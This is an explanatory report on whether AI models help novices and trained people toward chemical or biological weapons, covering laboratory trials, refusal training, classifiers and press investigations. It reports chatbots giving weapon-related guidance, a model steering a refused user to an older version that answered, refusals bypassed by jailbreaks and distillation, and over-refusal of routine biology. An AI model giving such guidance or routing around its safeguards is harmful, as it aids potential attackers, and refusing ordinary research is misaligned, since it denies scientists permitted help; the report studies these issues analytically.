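Mid-2025 models are now older models, so these trials bear directly on the claim that such models can already guide a novice. The evidence is mostly against a strong version of that claim. The models in Active Site's trial were generally better at biology than 2024 models, and no classifiers blocked their answers. If those models gave novices modest help at best, Llama 3.1 would probably have given no more.

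Four people completed the core tasks with models, and five completed them without. The models could be said to have guided those four, but the five other successes make it hard to credit the models.

Those five were about one in 15 of the novices who had only the internet for help, and they completed a demanding set of laboratory tasks in 156 hours. Whether or not language models help novices, this is evidence against the view that inexperience is a near-total barrier. The result also gives later trials a baseline, which Luca Righetti, who worked on the study, described as one of its main benefits in a post published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

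The participants had some disadvantages compared with a real attacker and some advantages. They were paid volunteers who could not study at home, while an attacker could work for longer, ask other people for help and care far more about succeeding. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and everything in it, simplified some of the work and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one project. The researchers warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate or as evidence that the participants could have set up a laboratory or carried out the whole project.

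The trials are much weaker evidence about current models. If wrong advice caused much of the participants' difficulty, a model that gives better advice could help considerably more, and the small effect in 2025 would be a poor guide to 2026. The improvement would be smaller if lack of laboratory skill was the larger cause. Results from the DNA assembly task suggest that both causes were substantial.

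Today's models will also be "older models" in a few years, and some of them are open-weight. A reassuring result about the older models of 2025 therefore can't be assumed to hold for those of 2028.

### The missing trials with trained people

Many people object that novices are the wrong group to study, because people with some biology training need less help and are better at spotting wrong answers. Anthropic's planning trials are consistent with this objection, since its testers found that the model helped people more when they already knew more.

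The arithmetic also supports the objection. If a model multiplied everyone's chance of success by an illustrative 1.3, a novice's chance would rise from 6.6% to 8.6%, a gain of two percentage points. A trained person's chance would rise from 40% to 52%, a gain of 12 points, which means six times as many extra successes per person.

On the other hand, trained people have less to learn from a model, so their ratio could well be lower. They are also a smaller group than the general public, and most have careers and colleagues, which may make them less likely to attempt an attack or more likely to be noticed. Nobody has the numbers needed to determine which group deserves more attention.

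No public laboratory trial appears to have compared how trained people perform with and without a model. Active Site's trial comes closest, because half of the participants studied biology or a related subject. The researchers found no evidence that prior biology experience changed how much models helped with growing cells. But nobody in the trial had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, so even the more experienced participants were beginners.

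The researchers also mention demonstrations in which AI systems sped up trained scientists' work. These show that experts can benefit, but estimating the uplift would require a group of similar experts doing the same task without a model.

According to METR's post, such trials are harder to run because experts are more difficult to recruit than students, and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. Studies with potentially dangerous applications also need closer oversight. Righetti wants researchers to begin with pilots now because they will need several attempts to get the design right.

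A trial of trained people could be smaller. In the illustration above, a trial would need about 2,800 novices per group for an 80% chance of detecting the gain, but only about 270 trained people per group, because more of them would succeed and each one would provide more information. The task would have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement, since a trial couldn't detect a gain on a task that every biologist can already do.

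### Trials under way

The results of laboratory trials will nearly always describe models that are no longer the newest. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people full-time for more than a year. METR compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, so laboratory trials are not vastly more expensive than a good benchmark. Righetti considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than a lack of money, and proposes a large trial about every six months to check whether the benchmarks can be trusted.

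That proposal works for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can tighten its safeguards if a trial shows that it is more dangerous than expected. Righetti accepts that the proposal doesn't work for a release that cannot be undone. For an open-weight model, the trial would have to come before release, and no developer currently waits a year for one.

Active Site has been collecting new data. In a job advertisement titled *Research Protocol Technician*, it sought people for eight weeks, from 26 June to 21 August 2026, for a project on how people with minimal biology experience teach themselves laboratory skills. It also advertised a second eight-week period, from 24 September to 20 November. The advertisements don't give the study's design or the models involved, and no results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

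The new data could also help researchers assess the older models. MATS's *Active Site*, a page that recruits research fellows to work with the organisation, describes a "2026 novice uplift study" that will produce conversation records, notebook entries and scores for each task. One suggested project is to combine these with the earlier data to estimate how the same participants would have done with a different model, which could in principle be Llama 3.1. The estimate would depend on assumptions about how novices react to worse advice, so the researchers would need to check it against at least a small trial in which people used the older model.

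## What is publicly known about chemical weapons

Most of the public evidence concerns biology. Brent and McKelvey's test case was biological, and their historical example involved an explosive bomb rather than a chemical weapon. The laboratory trials at Active Site and Los Alamos also used biological tasks.

Public controlled trials on chemical weapons have measured uplift only in planning work. Amazon ran the main trial, and Anthropic's chemistry trial for Claude Mythos 5 had just ten participants. No public trial appears to have tested whether a model helps with laboratory work.

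Neither trial used the models in Brent and McKelvey's paper. An earlier Anthropic trial comes closer because it used Claude 3, a model from 2024. According to Gupta and colleagues, it involved 30 experts, covered a mix of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and found no significant uplift. They give no separate result for chemistry, and their text and table are inconsistent about whether the trial had a control group.

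### Amazon's chemical trial

In Amazon's study, 137 people worked on the chemical scenario. Each had taken at least one college course in chemistry or a related subject, or the equivalent, but none had finished a degree in the field. In a six-hour session, 92 of them wrote a plan with a traditional search engine and 45 wrote one with Amazon's pre-release model. Later, 45 people in the search-engine group returned for four hours to revise their plans with the model.

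At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security rated each plan, without knowing whether its writer had used the model. They found no technical uplift in chemistry. The gains that came close to Amazon's threshold were in the non-technical parts of revised plans. Gupta and colleagues gave further work on these gains a low-to-medium priority.

Those gains are hard to attribute to the model. Nobody revised a plan without it, so some or all of the improvement may have come from having four more hours and a second look. The comparison between people who wrote plans from scratch is more reliable because it had a control group.

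That comparison could still have missed a useful effect. With groups of 45 and 92, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which would put the average person with the model ahead of about seven in ten people without it. After the correction for multiple comparisons, the difference would have to be larger to have the same chance of being detected.

Control groups are also getting harder to keep free of AI because, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, search engines increasingly build it into their results. Amazon's choice of a traditional search engine should have limited this problem.

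In Amazon's study, graders rated most of the model's chemical instruction as expert level, yet the chemical plans people made with it were no better technically than those made without it. Perhaps people found enough through ordinary searches, which would mean the model added little. Or perhaps they couldn't turn good advice into a good plan in six hours, in which case the model might help more if people had more time. The study doesn't show which explanation is right.

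Amazon has not named the model. It also changed the model's training and content filters after the study, so the results don't describe the version the public can use.

### Why results from biology don't carry over

Chemists do different work from the participants in Active Site's trial, so the estimate that models made success about 1.4 times as likely does not apply to chemistry.

It is unclear whether uplift in chemistry would be larger or smaller than in biology. Olvera points out that a trace of contamination usually matters less in chemistry, so written instructions might take a novice further there. But a chemical mistake can injure the person who makes it. Active Site's participants could repeat a failed task as often as they liked, which is much safer with harmless biological materials than with toxic chemicals.

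Nobody has published how often novices succeed at a comparable chemical task with only the internet. Without that baseline, we could not tell how many more people would succeed with a model's help, even if we knew the ratio by which it raises their success rate.

A chemical counterpart to Active Site's trial would need harmless tasks that specialists accept as a fair substitute for the dangerous work. Publishing the reasons for choosing those tasks could reveal which skills matter most. That may be one reason no such trial is public, although biologists faced a similar problem and still ran theirs.

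### What specialists told the Vienna researchers

Without laboratory results, the next best evidence is expert opinion. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2026), a paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, reports a year-long study of AI and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded the study. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed specialists, sent out a survey of about 150 questions and held a workshop to discuss the findings.

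Each chemical question received 17 to 34 answers, compared with 29 to 53 for each biological question. Respondents came from government, universities and industry, mostly in the United States and allied countries, and could skip questions outside their field.

Bajema and Zarka summarise the outlook for chemical weapons as "incremental gains, not a revolution". The specialists expected AI to help most with early research and planning. They thought producing a chemical and turning it into a weapon would still require advanced skills, suitable facilities and safe handling. They also expected people with some background in chemistry to gain more than complete beginners.

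Part of the argument is that an attacker has little reason to look for new methods, because methods for making traditional chemical weapons already exist. Many of the specialists added that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't act on the answers. That is plausible, but it is an assumption that an uplift trial should test. Active Site's internet-only group included several beginners who completed difficult biological work, so the specialists may underestimate some people.

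The survey is a useful record of what specialists believed in 2025, but a weak basis for estimating uplift. If 17 randomly chosen people split evenly on a question, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 24 percentage points. The respondents were not randomly chosen, so the real uncertainty is greater. The survey produced more than 200 pages of results, but the published overview mostly uses phrases such as "strong consensus" and doesn't give the answers to each question.

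It also covers several kinds of AI over the next five to ten years, including specialised tools that predict the properties of molecules. A respondent who expected such tools to help a government laboratory might expect a chatbot to help a beginner much less. Specialists can also be wrong about novices, as the virologists were when they overestimated how many novices would succeed in Active Site's trial.

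### What official bodies have published

Britain's AI Security Institute tests chemistry separately from biology. It has a set of more than 280 open-ended questions for each field, covering experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. Human experts scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology.

AISI reported in December 2025 that the best models scored about 60% higher than the biology experts in relative terms, which implies a score of about 61%. It wrote that chemistry was "quickly catching up" but gave no figure in the text. In the executive summary, AISI makes the stronger claim that models have far surpassed experts in both fields on some kinds of expertise.

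Some of the apparent gap could come from AISI reporting models' scores relative to experts' scores. The chemistry experts did better on their test than the biology experts did on theirs, so a model that scored 60% on both would be 58% ahead of the experts in biology but only 25% ahead in chemistry. The relative figures therefore can't show that models know less chemistry than biology.

Experts scored 38% in chemistry and 44% in biology on questions about troubleshooting experiments, and every frontier model that AISI tested in 2025 outperformed them. The largest lead, almost 90%, appears to be in biology. The published tests of whether models can write whole laboratory procedures covered only biology. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from judging how closely the tasks relate to weapons.

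The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers chemical and biological weapons together. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report found that models can produce laboratory instructions and help with troubleshooting, but that there is substantial uncertainty about how much this raises real-world risk, given the practical barriers to making such weapons. This is a fair summary of the biological evidence, but the uncertainty should be greater for chemistry, where there are no laboratory trials.

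The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty banning chemical weapons, set up a group of 15 specialists to study AI during 2025. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group judged that some tools that speed up legitimate chemistry could also reduce the time and expertise needed to design harmful chemicals. They were particularly interested in automated laboratories, which could reduce the need for hands-on skill, but found that these were still most common in advanced research.

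The group heard 26 presentations and did not measure uplift. Much of its report concerns specialised chemistry software, not language models. For example, it cites a well-known study in which a drug-discovery model proposed tens of thousands of molecules it predicted would be highly toxic. Predicting that a molecule is toxic doesn't show that anyone could make it, and the study did not involve a novice asking a chatbot for guidance.

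The group's main advice was to keep watching, because any single assessment would soon be out of date. It recommended that the OPCW hire AI specialists, help governments recognise misuse and work with the companies that sell AI chemistry tools. It also wanted the OPCW to use AI itself, for example to process governments' treaty declarations and to train inspectors.

### What developers have published

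Developers' reports contain less about chemistry than about biology. Anthropic ran a small chemistry trial, and its experts disagreed in their ratings of Mythos 5.1. Both concern trained people and new models, so they are weak evidence about novices using models from 2024.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more relevant to models that will be considered older in the future, because Beam is open-weight. The company rated Beam's effect on both chemical and biological weapons risk as "Limited".

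A model rated "limited" can still know a lot. Beam scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, while the typical expert scored no more than 31%. The test uses written questions, though, and Reflection AI cautions that a similar one, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, does not establish whether a model can help someone do better in the laboratory. The company also compared Beam's biological results with those of other open-weight models, which is a good way to judge what one more release adds but not how dangerous the models are altogether. If the chemical rating later proves too low, the company won't be able to recall the copies already downloaded.

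### How the two risks differ

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for lists of chemicals of concern, declarations by member states and inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable inspection system, which is why Ouagrham-Gormley wants to add one. Chemical and biological weapons both depend on materials and equipment with many legitimate uses, so governments can't ban them all. Bajema and Zarka conclude that it is still difficult to get large quantities of the necessary chemicals and that an attacker would risk detection and accidental exposure.

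Because a chemical does not reproduce, the harm from a chemical attack depends largely on how much the attacker releases and how many people it reaches. A contagious pathogen can keep spreading after the first victims fall ill, so a small release could cause a far larger disaster. But many biological agents are not contagious, and their effects are closer in scale to those of a chemical attack.

Gupta and colleagues compare their experts' estimates with a historical database of plots by people or groups outside government. The last two rows below show technical experts' average estimates for plans made with the model's help.

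| | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Known plots with an apparent intent to release an agent | 387 | 89 |
| Plots in which attackers used an agent | 214 (55%) | 23 (26%) |
| Plots that caused at least 100 casualties | 11 (3%) | 0 |
| Estimated chance that a plan would lead to a release | 11% | 7% |
| Estimated chance of at least 100 casualties | 11% | 2.6% |

Chemical plots have been more common than biological ones, and attackers have carried out a larger share of them. The record is less clear about mass casualties. None of the 89 biological plots was a mass-casualty case, but the true rate could still be about 3%, the same as for chemical plots. A historical count also can't show how likely the main worry about biology is, which is a very rare event that could be much worse than anything in the database.

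The experts' 11% estimate for chemical casualties was above the historical 3%, so the chemical plans crossed one of Amazon's warning thresholds. This doesn't show that the model made an attack more likely, because the threshold involved no comparison with plans written without the model. The estimate is also hard to believe, because the experts gave the same 11% chance to a release and to at least 100 casualties. Taken literally, this means that almost every release would cause mass casualties. Historically, 11 of the 214 attacks did, about 5%. Amazon's scenario involved a large public event, which could explain some of the difference but probably not all of it.

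### Why developers rate them together

Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 categories cover both chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI's "High" level applies to biology and chemistry together. This grouping makes practical sense because a model could help in similar ways in both fields, by finding and explaining information and suggesting why an experiment failed. The same kinds of test can measure that help, and McCaslin and colleagues wrote a single reporting standard for both fields. Toxins, which are poisons produced by living things, also belong partly to each field.

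A joint rating for chemical and biological risk is convenient for deciding when to add safeguards, since a serious concern in either field is enough. But it doesn't show which field caused the concern. Developers publish more biological tests than chemical ones, so a high joint rating may reflect the biological results and show very little about chemical risk.

Amazon's results varied widely between fields, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that developers need to evaluate each field separately. Developers could do that and still apply the same safeguards to chemical and biological risks, as long as they published a separate chemical result alongside the joint rating.

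## What refusal training does, and how it has held up in use

Developers use largely the same safeguards for chemical and biological questions, and the most basic is refusal training. Because it is part of the model, it may be the only safeguard on a downloaded copy.

### How a model learns to refuse

Pre-training doesn't teach a model to refuse requests, so a model that has only been pre-trained may well try to answer a dangerous question. Developers train it to refuse during post-training, usually in two steps.

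Refusal training starts with sample conversations in which a harmful request gets a polite refusal and a harmless one gets a full answer. People prepare these conversations, or another model does so from written rules. The training software then adjusts the weights until the model tends to respond in the same way. The harmless examples are needed because a model trained only on refusals would learn to refuse everything.

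In the feedback stage that follows, the model writes its own responses to a large set of requests, and people or software grade them. Responses that decline a harmful request or answer a harmless one score high, and those that do the reverse score low. Training software then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, and the process repeats many times.

The model learns patterns from examples rather than a list of forbidden questions, so it can decline a harmful request that the examples didn't include. It also sometimes refuses harmless questions that look dangerous and answers dangerous ones that look routine.

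OpenAI changed the feedback step for GPT-5. Its paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) argues that traditional refusal training works badly for dual-use requests, which could serve good or bad purposes, because it trains the model to either help or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. The newer method grades the answer instead. It penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards helpfulness, including indirect help such as suggesting a safer alternative.

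Suppose, for illustration, that graders rate helpfulness and safety from 0 to 1 and multiply the two. A dual-use question might produce these scores:

| Possible answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical detail | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation without the dangerous details | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

Training would push the model towards the general explanation, an option that a simple choice between helping and refusing leaves out.

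OpenAI found that GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3 on dual-use requests, and that its remaining failures were less severe. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and someone still has to decide which details are dangerous. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which tests models on matched versions of the same task, found that an answer can be unsafe even when it stays abstract.

### What the model still knows

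Refusal training makes a model less likely to give certain answers but leaves the knowledge behind them largely intact. OpenAI's trials with research-only versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o depended on that knowledge still being there. Keeping it out of a model takes other methods, such as filtering the training text.

Users can also tell from a refusal that they have hit a safeguard. Zhang and colleagues observed that outright refusals were often less effective than plausible but wrong answers, because a determined user who is refused may look elsewhere. But training models to mislead people would be a bad general policy, because a legitimate researcher could act on a false answer and nobody could fully trust the model's correct answers.

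Older models make mistakes that mislead people, as happened in Active Site's DNA assembly task. Some of the protection that people credit to a model's refusals may come from these mistakes instead.

### Requests with good and bad uses

In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic gives two examples of the dual-use problem. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A model that refused every question about pathogens and toxins would hinder this kind of work, but answering all of them would sometimes help people who want to cause harm.

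Harmful requests are also rare, which makes the trade-off worse. If 100 out of a million biology questions came from people who wanted to cause harm, a model that refused 95% of the harmful requests and 2% of the legitimate ones would stop 95 harmful requests. It would also refuse about 20,000 legitimate ones, or roughly 210 for every harmful request it stopped.

Suppose the developer loosens the rules, so that needless refusals fall by 17,000, to 3,000, but the model refuses only 85% of the harmful requests. It would then answer 15 harmful requests instead of 5. This change is probably worthwhile if the model gives an attacker little more help than a search engine would, but it is not if the model could guide a novice to a weapon.

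Researchers have found that models don't balance safety and usefulness very well. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) reports that models refused a significant share of routine biology tasks, hindering legitimate research. The refusals depended more on a request's wording than on the biology involved, so some of the caution was misplaced. On *OpenSafeIntent*, models that looked safe on average responded inconsistently to closely related versions of the same task. An average refusal rate can obscure both misplaced caution and inconsistency.

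Developers also disagree about how cautious to be. *BioTIER* (2026) describes some refusing broad categories of biology and others allowing most questions, at the risk of answering some that are highly relevant to misuse. *BioSecBench-Refusal* found large differences between companies but does not set a single correct refusal rate, because a chatbot open to everyone should meet a different standard from a service for verified scientists. That seems right, and it means a low refusal rate alone doesn't show that a developer has been careless.

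Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a cautious classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. In August 2026, Anthropic announced an update that reduced how often this happened by about 85% in its tests, mainly by letting through more ordinary health and educational questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic admits that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research.

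### Why a model's age matters

A model keeps the refusal training it had at release unless its developer updates it. That training covers the dangers the developer knew about at the time, and outside experts keep finding others. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, said of the companies, "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix."

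In the New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), Esvelt said that Anthropic had adjusted Claude's filters so that it would refuse to discuss a particular threat to agriculture. When reporters asked about the microbe in question, Claude declined and suggested continuing with a previous version, which then answered in detail.

Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said the switch was intentional because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. This policy can be sensible, because a weak model may well be safer than a strong one, even with looser safeguards, if it lacks the information to help. Brent and McKelvey dispute that assumption for models from 2024. The article doesn't settle the matter because it doesn't establish whether the older model's answer was correct or went beyond a textbook.

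Safeguards on older models also reflect what developers worried about at the time. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic says that its 2025 safeguards were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons, and that tests had clearly shown models such as Claude Opus 4 to be well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. This is consistent with Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4, which was about people with only basic training. But it means these models have looser safeguards against trained users.

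A developer's updates don't reach the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, points out that people can also remove the model's refusals. For Llama 3.1, then, how much information the model contains and how often its answers are wrong matter most.

Refusals can also be lost through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says its safeguards do not carry over to models that other laboratories distil from Claude without permission. In its own research, it found that distillation can pass on dangerous biological abilities even when the copied conversations contain little biology. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping such copying, but the finding is plausible because general reasoning ability helps with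 almost any subject. Even after a developer withdraws an older model, some of its abilities could remain in newer models with weaker refusals.

### What scientists showed The New York Times

In April 2026, The New York Times reported that publicly available models had described how to obtain biological material, turn it into a weapon and use it. Scientists whom AI companies had hired to test their products had shared more than a dozen chatbot conversations with its reporters. The newspaper withheld the most sensitive details.

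David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, tested a chatbot before its release and said that it offered parts of an attack plan without being asked. The company then added some safeguards, which Relman considered insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevented Relman from naming the company, so outsiders can't check whether the released version behaved any better.

Google's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes a report, gave an anonymous scientist about 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus. The scientist said the instructions were not entirely accurate but could still have helped someone considerably. Whether they would have helped a novice depends on which parts were wrong, and the article doesn't include that detail.

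Esvelt's best-known example involves a much older model, the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which gave him instructions for assembling a dangerous pathogen. The Times describes the instructions as accurate. A colleague took the unassembled components to a White House meeting on biological risks. This is the most direct press evidence that a chatbot could already produce correct guidance in 2023. But Esvelt is an expert who could judge and correct the instructions, and nobody carried them out. Like Brent and McKelvey's conversations, the example is therefore evidence about accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the instructions were usable or provided uplift.

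Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google added that Esvelt's conversations came from an earlier version of Gemini and contained only public, harmless information. It said its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" questions, including the one about the virus.

Google's reply is reassuring about its newest models, but it doesn't address the claim about older ones. If an earlier version gave a dangerous answer, fixing its successor protects people only if the earlier version is no longer available. The argument that the information was public is stronger, but the transcripts can't show how much searching the chatbots saved, because nobody did the same work with only a search engine.

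The Times showed the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. One of them, Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, found some of the ideas for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic." Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists, because experienced people often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an untrained person could build a virus but worried about experienced people. That fits the results of Anthropic's planning trials.

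The scientists chose which conversations to share, and the article doesn't report how many others ended in refusals. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses. The transcripts are still real, but a dozen selected conversations can't show how often an ordinary user would get such an answer.

In other tests in 2025 and 2026, journalists and developers also got past refusals in several products, according to the Times, Booth's *ChatGPT Instructed Researchers on How to Bomb a Sports Hall* (2025), and Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026).

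In the case closest to a person acting on a chatbot's answer, police in Gujarat, India, arrested a physician whom they accused of planning an attack and trying to extract a toxin. A lead investigator told the Times that the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, the information was already available online, and Google said it didn't know enough to comment. The article doesn't establish what the chatbots answered, whether the answers were right or whether the physician followed them. The physician was also a trained doctor rather than a novice. The case suggests that people planning attacks may consult chatbots, but it is not evidence of uplift.

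### The ChatGPT users in The Wall Street Journal

Three months later, a Wall Street Journal investigation reported that hundreds of ChatGPT users around the world had asked how to make poisons and biological weapons, according to Pearl's summary in Gizmodo. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations, and people familiar with the reviews said the specialists had judged some answers "deadly accurate".

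This is more worrying than an expert's test because the questions appear to have come from ordinary use. Employees reportedly said that a high-school biology student could follow some of the instructions, but they were giving an opinion on how clear the text was. No student tried it, and the laboratory trials give plenty of reason to doubt that a clear explanation is enough.

Summaries of the investigation differ on how many users got a useful answer. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) gives the impression that ChatGPT answered all of the hundreds of users in workable detail. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* says only some received step-by-step guides. The Decoder's version fits better with the specialists' verdict, which covered only some of the exchanges. None of the summaries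 gives the number of refusals, so the failure rate could be anywhere from low to very high.

Hundreds of people is also only roughly one in a million of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Some of them may have been students, novelists or people testing the product, so the number of questions is a poor guide to the number of would-be attackers. The answers are still unacceptable, because a single capable attacker would be enough to do harm.

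The investigation also raised doubts about OpenAI's own assessment. According to The Decoder, OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it might help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

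The summaries don't give OpenAI's reasons for the lower rating. Further tests may have shown that the model was less capable than OpenAI had feared, or commercial pressure may have influenced the decision. The executives' instruction is easier to defend, because needless refusals harm legitimate research, but it matters a great deal how many dangerous answers OpenAI was prepared to accept in exchange for fewer refusals.

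OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give safer partial answers. The Journal's findings don't refute OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 did better than o3, because a model can improve on average and still give some very bad answers when so many people use it.

OpenAI told the Journal that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, checks them for safety before release and can detect and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. It banned the users but did not notify the authorities. CybersecAsia notes that US law did not require it to. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days.

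OpenAI's policies give it a good deal of discretion over when to notify the police. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says the company may do so in "egregious cases", and *Our commitment to community safety* commits it to doing so when a conversation shows an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI may have reviewed every user and found no such risk, but outsiders can't check that judgement. A ban also doesn't stop someone from keeping an answer they have already received.

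The summaries include no report of a user making a poison or a weapon, but OpenAI can see only what people type, not what they do afterwards, so some may have. Pearl observes that most of the sinister help consumer chatbots have allegedly given so far was general advice and encouragement, which a reliable book could often have provided.

### The scientists Anthropic banned

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believed it was the first company to publish such evidence about its own products. It withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries.

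| Research | What the safeguards did | Help that Claude gave |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a virus, with work planned at a military institute | A classifier blocked the requests | Later, editing of research write-ups |
| How an animal virus adapts to mammals | Classifiers kept the work on two weaker models | Data analysis, ideas and study design |
| How a family of viruses evades the immune system | Did not block it | A complete grant application in about an hour |
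| A catalogue of venom components, with a medical aim | Mostly did not block it | Building the catalogue and a design tool |
| Redesigning toxins | Mostly did not block it | Design work and progress reports |

Classifiers did most of the blocking, so the cases are weak evidence of how well refusal training works by itself. They do show that the safeguards were narrow. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, and deliberately allowed the venom and toxin work because it could lead to new medicines. Anthropic now argues that no classifier can reliably judge a scientist's intent in such fields.

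The animal virus case is the most relevant to older models. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and then, after Anthropic deprecated it, with Claude Haiku 4.5, both released in 2025. Anthropic counts this as a success for its safeguards because the researcher could not use its stronger models. It estimates that the help was limited and "primarily clerical", but most scientists would not use that word for some of the help, which included ideas for studies and their design.

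Bans had only a limited effect. The military institute case involved a service that resold Claude access to researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The service also used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. One company's refusals therefore protect against such users only if its competitors' models refuse too.

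Headlines made the cases sound more sinister than the evidence supports. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, in The New York Times, described several "potential plots" but also reported that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude, so the bans do not show that anyone was working on a weapon. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

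The cases also don't show that Claude guided anyone to a weapon. The users were trained scientists with colleagues and apparently laboratories, and they might have done much the same work without a model. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat made worse by Claude. They are evidence that trained people want this kind of help and will go to some trouble to get it, which makes the lack of laboratory trials with trained people a more serious gap.

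Nobody outside Anthropic can check most of this. The company selected the cases, interpreted the conversations and estimated how much Claude had helped, and the unnamed scientists had no chance to give their side. Anthropic also sells the kind of vetted access it recommends as the solution. The animal virus project appeared to be at a very early stage, though the group probably already had samples of the virus, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the planned experiments went ahead. It shared its findings on the reselling service with government authorities, who are better able than the public to find out what happened in those laboratories.

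## Safeguards that do not rely on the model refusing

Anthropic could ban those scientists because it controlled their access to Claude. A developer with that control can also check each exchange with separate software, reserve sensitive work for people it has vetted, or withdraw a model. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this with copies people have already downloaded. For those copies, protection has to come from leaving dangerous information out of the model's training, or from controlling the materials a weapon requires.

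### Classifiers around hosted models

To build a classifier, Anthropic first writes rules, which it calls a constitution, about what to allow and block. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework but block help with making the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. Anthropic then generates artificial examples from the rules and trains the classifier on them. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports results for two versions of the classifier.

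| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by people and software trying to break it | Successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Up by 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of real use |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

In these tests, 86% of the attacks succeeded, so refusal training achieved little by itself. The attacks were designed to defeat that training, though, and an ordinary user who just asked a dangerous question would have succeeded much less often.

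The second version uses less compute because most exchanges get only a quick check. A small program called a probe reads the numbers that the model computes while it processes text. This adds almost no computation because the model has to produce those numbers anyway. If the probe finds something suspicious, a more powerful classifier examines the request and the answer together. The probe can therefore be oversensitive, since a false alarm leads to a closer look rather than a refusal.

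The two versions faced different tests, so the first row of the table doesn't show exactly how much protection improved. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the second version, reports more than 1,700 hours of testing in which no single attack drew out answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is good evidence against the possibility that one attack works on every question, but weaker evidence about partial answers, which could also be useful.

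Getting past the safeguards can also make a model worse at science. Anthropic found that some attacks cut a model's score on doctorate-level science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. A drop like that would matter a great deal in a long procedure, where errors compound. But other attacks hurt performance less, so developers can't rely on this effect.

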